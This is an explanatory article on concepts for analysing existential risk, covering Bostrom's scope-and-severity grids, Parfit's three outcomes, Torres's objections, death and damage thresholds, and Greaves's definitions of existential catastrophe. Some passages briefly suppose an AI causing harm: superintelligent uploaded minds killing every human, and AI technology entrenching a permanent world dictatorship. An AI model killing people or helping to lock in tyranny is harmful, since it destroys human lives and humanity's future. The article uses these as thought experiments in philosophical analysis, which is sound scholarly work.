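# Concepts for analysing existential risk: scope, severity, crunches, shocks and trajectory changes

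## What these concepts are for, and the ideas they rest on

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity and any intelligent successors before their time, or that permanently destroys most of their potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Humanity could survive indefinitely and still suffer an existential catastrophe, if it lived under conditions that ruled out most of what it could have achieved. A global catastrophe is any disaster that does serious harm across the world, whether or not humanity can recover from it. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, among the disasters from which humanity could eventually recover.

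Philosophers and risk analysts have developed a small set of terms for classifying existential risks and some methods for estimating them. Much of this work rests on older ideas from probability theory and moral philosophy.

### Why trial and error fails

People learn to manage most risks by having accidents and studying them. An aeroplane crashes, investigators find the cause, and regulators change the rules for the next aeroplane. Bostrom lists disasters that have shaped human attitudes to risk in this way, among them Chernobyl, Bhopal, droughts, two world wars, influenza, smallpox and AIDS. Most of humanity survived even these disasters and could learn from them, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

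The method also fails for existential catastrophes that leave survivors, because the loss is permanent by definition. Even if the survivors understood what went wrong, they would have no second attempt in which to apply what they learned.

Bostrom concludes that societies have to act on foresight, by looking for new types of threat and paying for prevention before anything has happened. He also gives reasons to expect them to do this badly. Their institutions and moral norms grew out of experience with smaller disasters, and people may struggle to take seriously a kind of event no one has witnessed. Markets also tend to supply too little safety from extinction because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom adds that even a world government would capture only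 a small fraction of the benefit, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born yet.

Some existential risks, like ordinary ones, can be estimated from past events. Small asteroids strike the Earth more often than large ones, and the record of small impacts helps astronomers estimate how often one large enough to destroy our species should arrive. Bostrom concedes this in a footnote to the 2002 paper, but holds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Foresight also has dangers. Few institutions can get their precautions right the first time, and Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative threats to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties. He thinks a poor imitation of foresight could increase the total risk.

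### Risk, hazard and expected value

A hazard is a thing or process that could do harm, such as an asteroid on a crossing orbit or a virus in a laboratory freezer. A risk is the prospect of that harm. Bostrom describes a risk as a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so judging how serious a risk is requires a standard for how bad the possible outcomes would be, as well as physical facts such as the asteroid's mass and speed. Given a standard, he characterises the seriousness of a risk by how many people are exposed to it, how badly it would affect them, and how probable it is.

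The usual way to combine a probability with a size of loss is expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a town of 5,000 people faces a 2 per cent chance, this decade, of a flood that would kill everyone in it. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100. A barrier would halve the chance of the flood, reducing the expected deaths to 50. For the same money, the town could buy an ambulance that would certainly save 20 lives. The barrier is the better purchase by expected value because it saves 50 lives on average, compared with the ambulance's 20, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that the barrier will save nobody.

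Existential risks are an extreme case of this calculation, because the loss would be enormous and its probability may be small. Philosophers disagree about whether the product of the two should still guide decisions in such cases. Bostrom relies heavily on expected value but acknowledges unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities and infinite values.

### Subjective probability and the first atomic test

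The 2 per cent in the flood example was taken as known, which is reasonable enough because a hydrologist can count how many floods have occurred in how many years. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so if a probability is simply a frequency in a run of similar cases, the probability of extinction has no clear meaning.

The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a written summary of a podcast interview with a historian of ideas, traces this approach to an eighteenth-century essay by the minister Thomas Bayes. Bayes's rule showed how to reason numerically about an event before any repeated trials of it. By degree of belief, Bostrom means roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence now available. A probability in this sense applies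 at a particular date and changes as the evidence changes.

He gives the example of a traveller who cannot tell whether an empty cave has a hungry lion inside. She should stay out if the expected harm of entering exceeds the expected benefit. The cave is unsafe for her in the sense that matters to her decision, and learning the next day that it never held a lion would not show that her caution was a mistake.

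The historical counterpart is the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes this as apparently the first catastrophe mechanism that anyone considered seriously. The fear was that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the next region of air, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. The burning could spread only if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. A report that Emil Konopinski and two other Manhattan Project scientists wrote in 1946 found that losses to radiation always exceed the gains, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*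 recounts.

Konopinski had reached the reassuring answer before the test, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the event. With hours to go, the physicist Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world. (The winner of such a bet could never collect, which is why Bostrom declines to define the probability of extinction by betting odds.)

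So the feared outcome was physically impossible. Bostrom nevertheless calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the disaster had some probability given what was known at the time, and people can base decisions only on what they know. Oddly, this usage means that a calculation can reduce a risk without changing anything physical. It also means that any fear nobody has yet refuted counts as a risk of some size, so decisions should depend on how large the risk is.

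In this case the size is hard to pin down. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, write that scientists quickly dismissed the worry. The 1946 report, though, left open a distant chance that the burning might spread in some more complicated way than it had analysed, and it called for further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also discusses a disputed figure of three in a million for the chance of disaster. If we assume that figure and a 1945 world population of roughly 2.3 billion, the expected number of deaths from ignition is about 7,000.

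That sum counts only the people then alive.

### Parfit's three outcomes

On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered whether future people count by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He thought most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

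Parfit's reason is the length of the future. If only deaths in the war counted, he would be wrong, because 99 times as many people die in the step from peace to the first war as in the step from the first war to the second. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, the 6,000 years of civilisation so far would fill about half a second. A war that kills everyone also prevents the rest of that history.

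Parfit expected support from two groups with very different values. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree because the destruction of mankind would vastly reduce the happiness that could have existed. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already called it the greatest conceivable crime. People who care little for sums of happiness but a great deal for the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Parfit thought that ethics had the most potential for progress, since by his reckoning many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960.

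The judgement rests on several assumptions, including that the surviving 1 per cent would eventually rebuild civilisation. If they never did, the first war would destroy most of the future that the second would, and the difference in how bad they are would be smaller.

A more contested assumption is that the absence of future people is a loss, although nobody would be there to suffer it. On a person-affecting view of morality, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and never existing is not worse for anyone. Parfit looked beyond such views because of what he called the Non-Identity Problem. A large choice about energy policy, for example, changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. If the riskier policy causes a catastrophe centuries later, its victims would not have existed under the safer one, so the choice was not worse for them, provided their lives were worth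 living. Yet there is surely some objection to it. This problem led Parfit towards principles that judge outcomes by the quality and quantity of the lives in them, whoever lives those lives. In a later paper he argued that an outcome can be better because the people in it have lives more worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

Parfit admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of how much value an extra life adds. If every additional life worth living adds value without limit, then some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives, a result he named the Repugnant Conclusion. One way to avoid it is to cap the value of happiness in any one period while leaving the badness of suffering unlimited. But then a century with enough people in it is bad even if only one person in ten billion has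 a wretched life, and a future made up of such centuries would be worse than no future. Parfit could not believe that either, and he left it to others to find a theory that avoids both results.

Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison and builds on it with assumptions he acknowledges are simplified: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Together with estimates of how many people could one day live, these assumptions make the expected loss from existential risk far outweigh almost everything else. Someone who rejects them and is unmoved by the future of art and science can still regard extinction as a horror for the people it kills, but has much less reason to agree with Parfit about the second gap.

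### How the field developed

The idea that humanity could go extinct is surprisingly recent. Beard and Torres point out that naturalists largely denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished animals. Earlier ideas about the end of the world were mostly religious and, according to Hear This Idea, usually involved conscious life continuing somewhere else. Novelists and poets took up extinction in the nineteenth century. Scientists gave sustained attention to the risk of global catastrophe only after 1945, mainly because of nuclear weapons. A 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

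In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction. Bostrom referred readers to it in his 2002 paper, which defined existential risk and gave a first classification of such risks. He also complained there that more scholarly work had been done on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2008 he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which specialists wrote about particular dangers, including many that humanity would probably survive.

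In 2002, Bostrom classified failures by comparison with a "posthuman" future of technologically enhanced beings. In 2013, he replaced that standard with technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. The change matters because, as Beard and Torres argue, the field's first wave rested on a transhumanist outlook, which favours using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. They distinguish two later waves. The second grew out of effective altruism and its concern with creating as much value as possible over the long term. The third draws on disaster studies and environmental science and focuses less on ethics. The earlier waves continued alongside the later ones, and writers from all three still use the same words, sometimes with different meanings.

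Parfit's first war illustrates what these concepts are for. Scope and severity measure how many people the war harms and how badly. Terms such as crunch, a future in which human life continues but its development is permanently thwarted, classify what happens to the survivors. Analysts use the concepts of shocks, slow pressures and vulnerabilities to explain how the war came about and why a society withstood it or collapsed. They use the idea of a trajectory change, a lasting change in the path of civilisation, to compare the war with quieter events whose effects might last as long, such as one set of values becoming permanent. They also use methods for estimating how likely any of this is when no one has seen it happen.

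## Scope and severity as a grid of risks

Risks differ in how many people they threaten, from one person to everybody, and in how severe the harm would be, from a minor nuisance to death. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom used these two differences, scope and severity, as the axes of a grid and identified existential risk by its position on it. Later versions added time to the scope axis. This dealt with some awkward cases, but that axis then measured both how widely a disaster spreads and how long it lasts.

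### The grid of 2002

The 2002 version of the grid has six boxes, formed by combining three scopes with two intensities. Scope is the size of the group of people at risk. A personal risk threatens an individual, a local risk a larger group such as a nation, and a global risk all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the disaster would affect each member of the group. An endurable disaster may destroy a great deal, but its victims can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly, radically reducing their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to.

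| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Car is stolen | Death |

The existential box contains more than extinction, because an outcome can be terminal without killing anyone. Bostrom's examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a people.

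A disaster's place on the grid depends on the group chosen, because its intensity is judged for that group. Bostrom thought humanity could endure a ten-year Nazi-style empire, but that the same empire could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted. He also thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, though it might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targeted.

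Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension. A risk's box shows how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is. Somebody's car will almost certainly be stolen tonight, whereas most of the disasters that could go in the existential box will never happen. He also remarks that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if people's actions can significantly change its probability. His 2013 account of seriousness, however, uses only scope, severity and probability.

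### The grid of 2013

The grid in Bostrom's 2013 paper has five scopes and three levels of severity, his new word for intensity. The table below has his definitions in the headings and his examples in the cells.

| Scope | Imperceptible (barely noticeable) | Endurable (significant harm that does not completely ruin quality of life) | Crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life) |
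|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (humanity over all, or almost all, future generations) | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational (humanity for numerous generations) | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global (the entire human population or a large part of it) | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
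| Local (a geographical region or a distinct group) | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal (only one person) | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The top two rows of the 2013 grid are for risks that affect future generations. In 2002, the global level included humanity's successors as well as people now alive. The global row now covers only disasters that affect people living at roughly the same time. The box for global disasters of the worst severity, which held existential risks in 2002, now has a temporary tyranny as its example. Existential risks have moved up two rows and are now those with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity.

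Bostrom says that, for any fixed probability, risks become more serious towards the upper right of the grid. A genocide is worse than a recession in one country because it is further right in the same row. The grid does not rank genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, because genocide is further right but lower down. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen boxes, 30 are like this. To rank them, an analyst would need to weigh harming more people against harming people more severely. This problem does not arise for existential risks, because they are in the top right-hand corner.

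The words "at least" leave room for something worse, and in a note to the paper Bostrom extends each axis by one step. A risk of cosmic scope would also destroy the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise elsewhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth could ever affect. A particle-accelerator accident of the kind he speculates about in his 2002 paper would have this scope, since it would set off a bubble of destruction that expanded through the galaxy and beyond at the speed of light. He adds that current physical theory seems to rule this out. Hellish severity would cover states much worse than death or nonexistence, if such states exist. Bostrom mentions horrible incurable diseases as an example but doesn't develop the idea.

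Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that leaving the hellish column empty implies that extinction is the worst possible outcome. In their own table, they fill the column with extended torture followed by death for a person and a "global hellscape" for a whole civilisation. As evidence that people recognise fates worse than death, they cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses. A majority judged incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave their beds to be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that people make such judgements in advance rather than from experience.

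Their paper also shows that the grid simplifies outcomes by giving each one a single severity for the whole group. They imagine a simple moral calculus that scores a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If 6 billion people in a world of 10 billion have unhappy lives and the other 4 billion have happy ones, the total is −2 billion. On this calculus, that world is worse than one with nobody in it, but no single severity column in the grid describes how its whole population is faring.

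Daniel's talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* places the risk of suffering on this scale in the far corner of the extended grid, where scope is cosmic and severity hellish. He gives factory farming as a present-day example of severity worse than death, on the view that chickens in battery cages would be better off never having existed. Bostrom's definitions of scope refer to people and humanity, so they would need rewording before the grid could include the chickens.

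### Four hard cases

The 2002 definitions misclassify ageing. Because it kills everyone who does not die of something else first, they make it global and terminal, and so an existential catastrophe already in progress. But humanity has survived ageing throughout its history by having children. In 2013 Bostrom put ageing one row below the existential box, as trans-generational and crushing.

The new position makes sense only if ageing will end one day. If it never does, it will kill people in every future generation, which makes it pan-generational and crushing under the literal definitions. Bostrom could accept this result. He thinks a technologically mature civilisation could modify human biology, so a humanity that could never overcome ageing would probably have failed to reach maturity, which is one of his classes of existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that mortal people could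 have an excellent future will think the grid misclassifies ageing.

The 2013 grid puts a temporary global tyranny in the crushing column, although the ten-year empire was endurable in the 2002 grid. The ratings differ because severity in 2002 was measured for humankind including its successors, which could recover once the empire fell. In 2013 it is measured for the people living under the tyranny, many of whom would die or never regain a decent life. The tyranny's row depends on how long it lasts. If it continued for many generations, it would move up to the same row as ageing, and if it never ended it would be an existential catastrophe.

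Genocide is a local disaster of the worst severity in both versions, but a successful genocide has permanent effects, because it kills the members of a people and prevents all later generations of that people from existing. The local row doesn't separate permanent harms from temporary ones, so it includes both genocide and a recession that ends in eighteen months. The higher rows are for lasting harms, but Bostrom defines them by their effect on humanity, and most of humanity may live on much as before after a genocide.

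In 2002 Bostrom counted a stifling cultural or religious era as endurable "provided" it was transitory, but nobody living at the start of such a dark age can know how long it will last. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence at the time supports a 99 per cent chance of the dark age ending within a thousand years and a 1 per cent chance of it never ending. The grid classifies outcomes, and a single event can have several possible outcomes in different boxes, each with its own probability. Bostrom treats nuclear war in this way when he says that an all-out war counts as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure it would not exterminate humankind.

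The dark age also reveals a problem with severity. If the 1 per cent chance comes true, the dark age becomes pan-generational, but people may still find their lives worth living, perhaps no worse than most lives in the past. If it remains endurable, it belongs beside the destruction of cultural heritage, outside the existential box. Yet Bostrom says that when humanity survives but permanently fails to develop, the outcome is pan-generational and crushing, just as extinction is. This fits the definition of crushing severity only if the "drastic reduction" in quality of life is measured against what people could have had, rather than what they have now or had before, so that even a comfortable life can count as crushed. The definition does not mention this comparison.

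### Torres's objections

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) turned the difficulty about genocide into a general objection to an intermediate version of the grid, from Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book. That version has three severities and four scopes: personal, local, global and transgenerational. A transgenerational disaster affects the present population and all the generations that could come to exist. Torres objects that the first three scopes are about geography and the fourth is about history. They are not alternatives, because a disaster of any geographical size can have short or lasting effects.

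The clearest example is a survivable mutation in the germline, the cells that pass genes to children. The mutation might affect only one person at any given moment, which makes it personal and endurable, but that person's descendants may inherit it indefinitely. The 2008 grid has no box for a personal harm that lasts for generations. Torres makes the same point with two local disasters. The bombing of Hiroshima has affected several generations, whereas Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York City in 2012, had no comparable legacy.

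The remedy is to ask separately how many people a disaster affects at one time and how many it affects over time. About two weeks later, Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, proposed a scheme with three dimensions: spatial scope, temporal scope and intensity. In temporal scope, a harm is either generational, lasting one generation or a few, or transgenerational, meaning more or less permanent. A terminal disaster, in the dictionary sense of the word, leaves no survivors in the group it affects.

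| Torres's example | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survivable skin cancer | Personal | Generational | Endurable |
| A survivable germline mutation | Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy | Local | Generational | Endurable |
| The volcanic winter after the Toba eruption | Global | Generational | Endurable |
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal |
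| A permanent and oppressive world regime | Global | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| An all-out nuclear war that kills everyone | Global | Transgenerational | Terminal |

In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković printed ageing with a question mark because it was awkward to classify. It is easier to place in Torres's scheme. Torres classes it as global, terminal and generational because it kills every individual within a generation or so but leaves the population in existence.

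The 2013 grid, whose pan-generational row Torres sets aside, does not resolve the main objection, because space and time still share an axis and the germline mutation still has no box. This flaw matters little at the top of the grid, because an existential catastrophe has the greatest extent in both space and time, which both schemes can express. It matters more to anyone studying smaller losses that last forever, such as the end of a language or of an island state.

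Torres's scheme also has a gap, because it has only two levels of temporal scope and a dark age of two thousand years is too long to be generational and too short to be permanent. Torres uses the word "transgenerational" inconsistently for such intermediate cases. The January essay applies it to the effects of Hiroshima because several generations have dealt with them, but in February it means something close to irreversible. Bostrom's distinction between numerous generations and almost all of them would help here, and a grid could keep it while still separating time from space.

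The second drawback is that existential risks no longer occupy a single box. Torres had earlier suggested reserving the term for disasters that kill everyone, but came to think that some survivable ones deserve it too, since humanity could neither recover nor learn from them. In the new scheme, existential risks therefore fill one box (global, transgenerational and terminal) and the worst part of another (global, transgenerational and endurable). An analyst must still decide how bad a permanent regime has to be to count as existential, because the axes don't define that threshold.

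Torres's remaining complaints are about the severity axis, and the 2013 version answers some of them. In 2008 a terminal disaster was one that caused death or permanently and drastically reduced quality of life, so people could survive a "terminal" event. Renaming the category "crushing" fixed this. Torres also thought it redundant to require permanence in both scope and severity, and the existential box still does. A third complaint is that imperceptible harm is a mild kind of endurable harm and should not have its own column. That is true in the ordinary sense of "endurable", but Bostrom defines an endurable risk as one that causes significant harm, so the two columns do not overlap.

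The word "permanent" may also be too restrictive. Read strictly, it would exclude a disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years before recovery. Bostrom softened the requirement in 2013 by writing "all, or almost all, future generations". Whether the billion-year disaster counts under this wording depends on how much of the future is left after the recovery.

The January essay also discusses whose extinction matters. If the group is the species *Homo sapiens*, its gradual evolution into wiser and kinder descendants is an existential catastrophe, which seems absurd. Bostrom avoids this by taking "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. But Torres describes an opposite case, in which uploaded copies of a religious extremist's mind become superintelligent, kill every human being and flourish among the stars. Earth-originating intelligent life survives and its potential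 may be undiminished, so this would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Torres tentatively suggests defining the group as the present population or any future population that we care about. That gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it makes scope depend on people's values as well as on how many are affected.

### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Neither of Bostrom's grids specifies how many deaths make a disaster global, or how much damage is significant. People comparing risks or deciding which to fund work on may want numbers. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, published two reference points from his work with Ćirković. A catastrophe that killed 10,000 people or caused 10 billion dollars of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count as global. One that killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion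 dollars of economic damage would count, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed.

The two points are a factor of a thousand apart, and a disaster that kills a million people falls between them. In a review of the 2008 book, Baum (2009) restated the upper point as a definition of a global catastrophe, requiring roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, or more. This definition is easier to apply, but it treats a clear example of a global catastrophe as the minimum. Both pairs of figures also equate one death with a million dollars of damage. As prices rise and the world economy grows, disasters of the same physical size will cross the dollar threshold more easily.

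Other descriptions avoid numbers. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in a reprint of a 2018 paper on classifying global catastrophic risks, describe scenarios that could in severe cases kill "a significant portion of the human population". The American research organisation RAND (2024) assessed six threats and hazards in connection with the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It describes the Act's broader goal as reducing risk to human civilisation, which emphasises a disaster's effects on society. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger use one of the stricter definitions. Their 2018 scale, adapted from Bostrom's grid, reserves the term global catastrophic risk for disasters that would kill at least a billion people. Its trans-generational level is a collapse of civilisation that lasts several generations but is not permanent.

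Whether the Black Death was a global catastrophe depends on the definition. By a common estimate, the plague killed a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, or about a tenth of all the people in the world. If the world population was then about 400 million, some 40 million people died, which is well above a threshold of 10 million deaths but far below a threshold of a billion. It was a borderline case by a standard of 10 per cent of humanity. A plague that killed the same proportion of people today would kill about 800 million, still fewer than a billion. Some would call the Black Death a local disaster if "global" describes geography rather than the number of dead, because it left large parts of the world untouched.

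Fewer than a billion people were alive in the fourteenth century, so a disaster that killed everyone would have fallen short of a threshold of one billion deaths. A fixed threshold can therefore be too high to include extinction, or low enough to include disasters from which humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed at least 10 million people, and Bostrom observes that they barely show on a graph of world population over the last century.

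Replacing the number with a proportion solves the first problem but not the second. Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of humanity is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild, and a much smaller war would be one if it destroyed something essential to recovery. Even a threshold of 100 per cent would be too restrictive, because some existential catastrophes need not kill anyone. Humanity could gradually lose its fertility, and the last generation could die of old age. Or a world government could become impossible to remove and keep each generation from achieving more than a small part of what it otherwise might have, even as the population grew.

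## What makes a catastrophe existential

If no number of deaths can separate existential catastrophes from other disasters, the definition needs another criterion. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four candidates: extinction, loss of value, loss of expected value and loss of potential. She prefers loss of expected value, but thinks it matters more that writers make clear which definition they are using.

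### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. This is easy to understand, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. But the definition includes some harmless events and leaves out some terrible ones.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the heat death of the universe will make life impossible. Greaves points out that extinction at that point would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. Bostrom calls extinction premature if it comes before technological maturity. He would call a civilisation an existential success if it realised a reasonably large part of its potential before heat death.

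Greaves says it should not count either if *Homo sapiens* evolves into worthy successors, is replaced by other beings that are just as intelligent and just as capable of having good lives, or moves to other planets. She therefore revises the proposal to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

The revised wording still has an odd consequence, because a species that evolved intelligence on Earth millions of years after humans died out would be Earth-originating too. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, avoids this by referring to humanity "or its descendants". It also considers, but rejects, defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of the universe's potential for value. Under that definition, human extinction might not count if distant aliens were going to fill the universe with good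 lives anyway.

Greaves agrees that human extinction should count as an existential catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation succeeds. She is interested in how much value the event destroys, rather than the fraction of all value in the cosmos that is lost.

Even the improved definition leaves out disasters that could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a permanent, worldwide totalitarian regime, and climate change that greatly reduces how many people the Earth can support but does not bring extinction any closer.

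A definition based on extinction can also date a catastrophe wrongly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. The definition places the catastrophe at the eruption, but the worst of the damage happened when the regime took control, because some event was then bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

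### Value that is actually lost

A broader definition can include any event that is about as bad as extinction or worse. On one version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes that value to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It excludes the happiness of aliens who never meet us, because our extinction wouldn't affect their happiness.

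Under this version, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how history turns out, so people can never be sure at the time whether they are living through one. Similarly, people at the start of a dark age cannot be sure that one has begun. People can still estimate the probability of such a loss and try to prevent it.

Its stranger results come from ordinary events with unlucky consequences. Suppose you help someone across a road. The short delay changes whom people meet and which children they have, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent world dictatorship. Helping them led to an enormous loss, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict odd but not obviously wrong. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people cross roads, since refusing could just as easily have led to such a dictatorship.

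One way to avoid the verdict is to count only harms that are part of the event. We call the Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because the deaths it caused were part of it, whereas the dictatorship is clearly not part of crossing the road. But this rule would also disqualify extinction, because most of the loss from extinction comes long afterwards. Another way is to ignore losses that follow from an event through a chain of unpredictable accidents. Greaves thinks that anyone who does this might as well define existential catastrophe by expected value.

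### Expected value and the fraction α

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe in 2015 as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They reached this definition by considering a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, so it is unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. We have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent a takeover with no escape, so it would be strange to exclude it. But it would also be strange to count it if humanity then escaped and recovered. Under the expected value definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, because most of the expected value is lost then, even if humanity later escapes.

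Greaves turns the idea into a condition. In a simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the world's whole history, given the evidence that the person making the judgement has at the time. E(C) is the expected value supposing that C happens, and E(X) is the expected value supposing that X, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, happens. The left-hand side is therefore the loss from C, and the expression in square brackets is the loss from extinction. α is a number less than 1 that sets how large the fraction must be.

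The condition compares two differences, so the zero point of the value scale doesn't matter. If we add 1,000 to the value of every possible history to account for everything that has already happened, both differences stay the same.

Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She regards this vagueness as a merit, since the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. With a threshold of this kind, two events can each fall short of it even though their combined loss exceeds it. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, the future has an expected value of 100, and α is one half. A war that reduces expected value from 100 to 60 is not an existential catastrophe, because the loss of 40 is less than half of 100. A pandemic that then reduces it from 60 to 36 is not one either, because the loss of 24 is less than half of 60. Yet a single event that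 reduced expected value from 100 to 36 would qualify.

So whether an existential catastrophe has occurred depends partly on how we divide history into events. The war and the pandemic are an existential catastrophe if we treat them as one event. If we treat them as two, neither is existential, and a government that worked only to prevent existential catastrophes would have no reason to prevent either. With a lower α, each of these two events would count as existential, but a longer series of smaller losses could still add up to the same total without any one of them counting.

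The condition also measures each loss against the expected value that remained just before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters the dictatorship and later loses its slight chance of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes. Suppose the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 10, and losing the chance of escape reduces it to 1. The second loss is only 9, less than a quarter of the loss from the war, but it counts as existential and the war does not. Knowing that an event is an existential catastrophe is therefore not enough to rank it against other disasters.

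### The secret lock-in

To apply the condition, we need to know what it means to suppose that C happens. Comparing people's expectations before and after C doesn't always work, because nobody has expectations after extinction, and the subjects of a permanent dictatorship may have no evidence that it is permanent.

Greaves tests other ideas on a case she calls the secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have powerful AI technology that makes their rule permanent, and only their inner circle knows this. Intuitively, the takeover is the existential catastrophe. If the public later discovered the truth, it would be terrible news but not a second catastrophe, because the future was already lost.

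This example, with invented numbers, shows how a calculation can go wrong. Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the dictatorship is permanent. The future is worth 0, the same as extinction, if the dictatorship is permanent and 100 if people overthrow it, so the expected value is 90. Now consider the event in which the public finds compelling evidence that the dictatorship is permanent.

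The standard way to suppose that something happens is to condition on it. We discard every possibility in which the public finds no such evidence and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Compelling evidence is usually accurate, so the dictatorship is permanent in most of the remaining possibilities. If it is permanent in 95 per cent of them, the expected value falls from 90 to 5. This loss of 85 exceeds the threshold of 45 that applies when α is one half, so conditioning makes the discovery an existential catastrophe. This happens because conditioning treats evidence of a loss as if it were the cause.

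Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which measures the difference the discovery itself would make. We take each possibility in which the public finds no evidence, keep its earlier history fixed, and work out what would have happened if they had found some. We then move the probability of the original possibility to the altered one. Finding evidence cannot turn a temporary dictatorship into a permanent one, so the chance of a permanent dictatorship stays at 10 per cent and expected value stays at 90. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the evidence the public finds is convincing but misleading. The discovery does not lower expected value, so it is not a catastrophe.

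Philosophers use the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which one of the player's choices is good evidence that a large prize is already there but does not cause it to be there.

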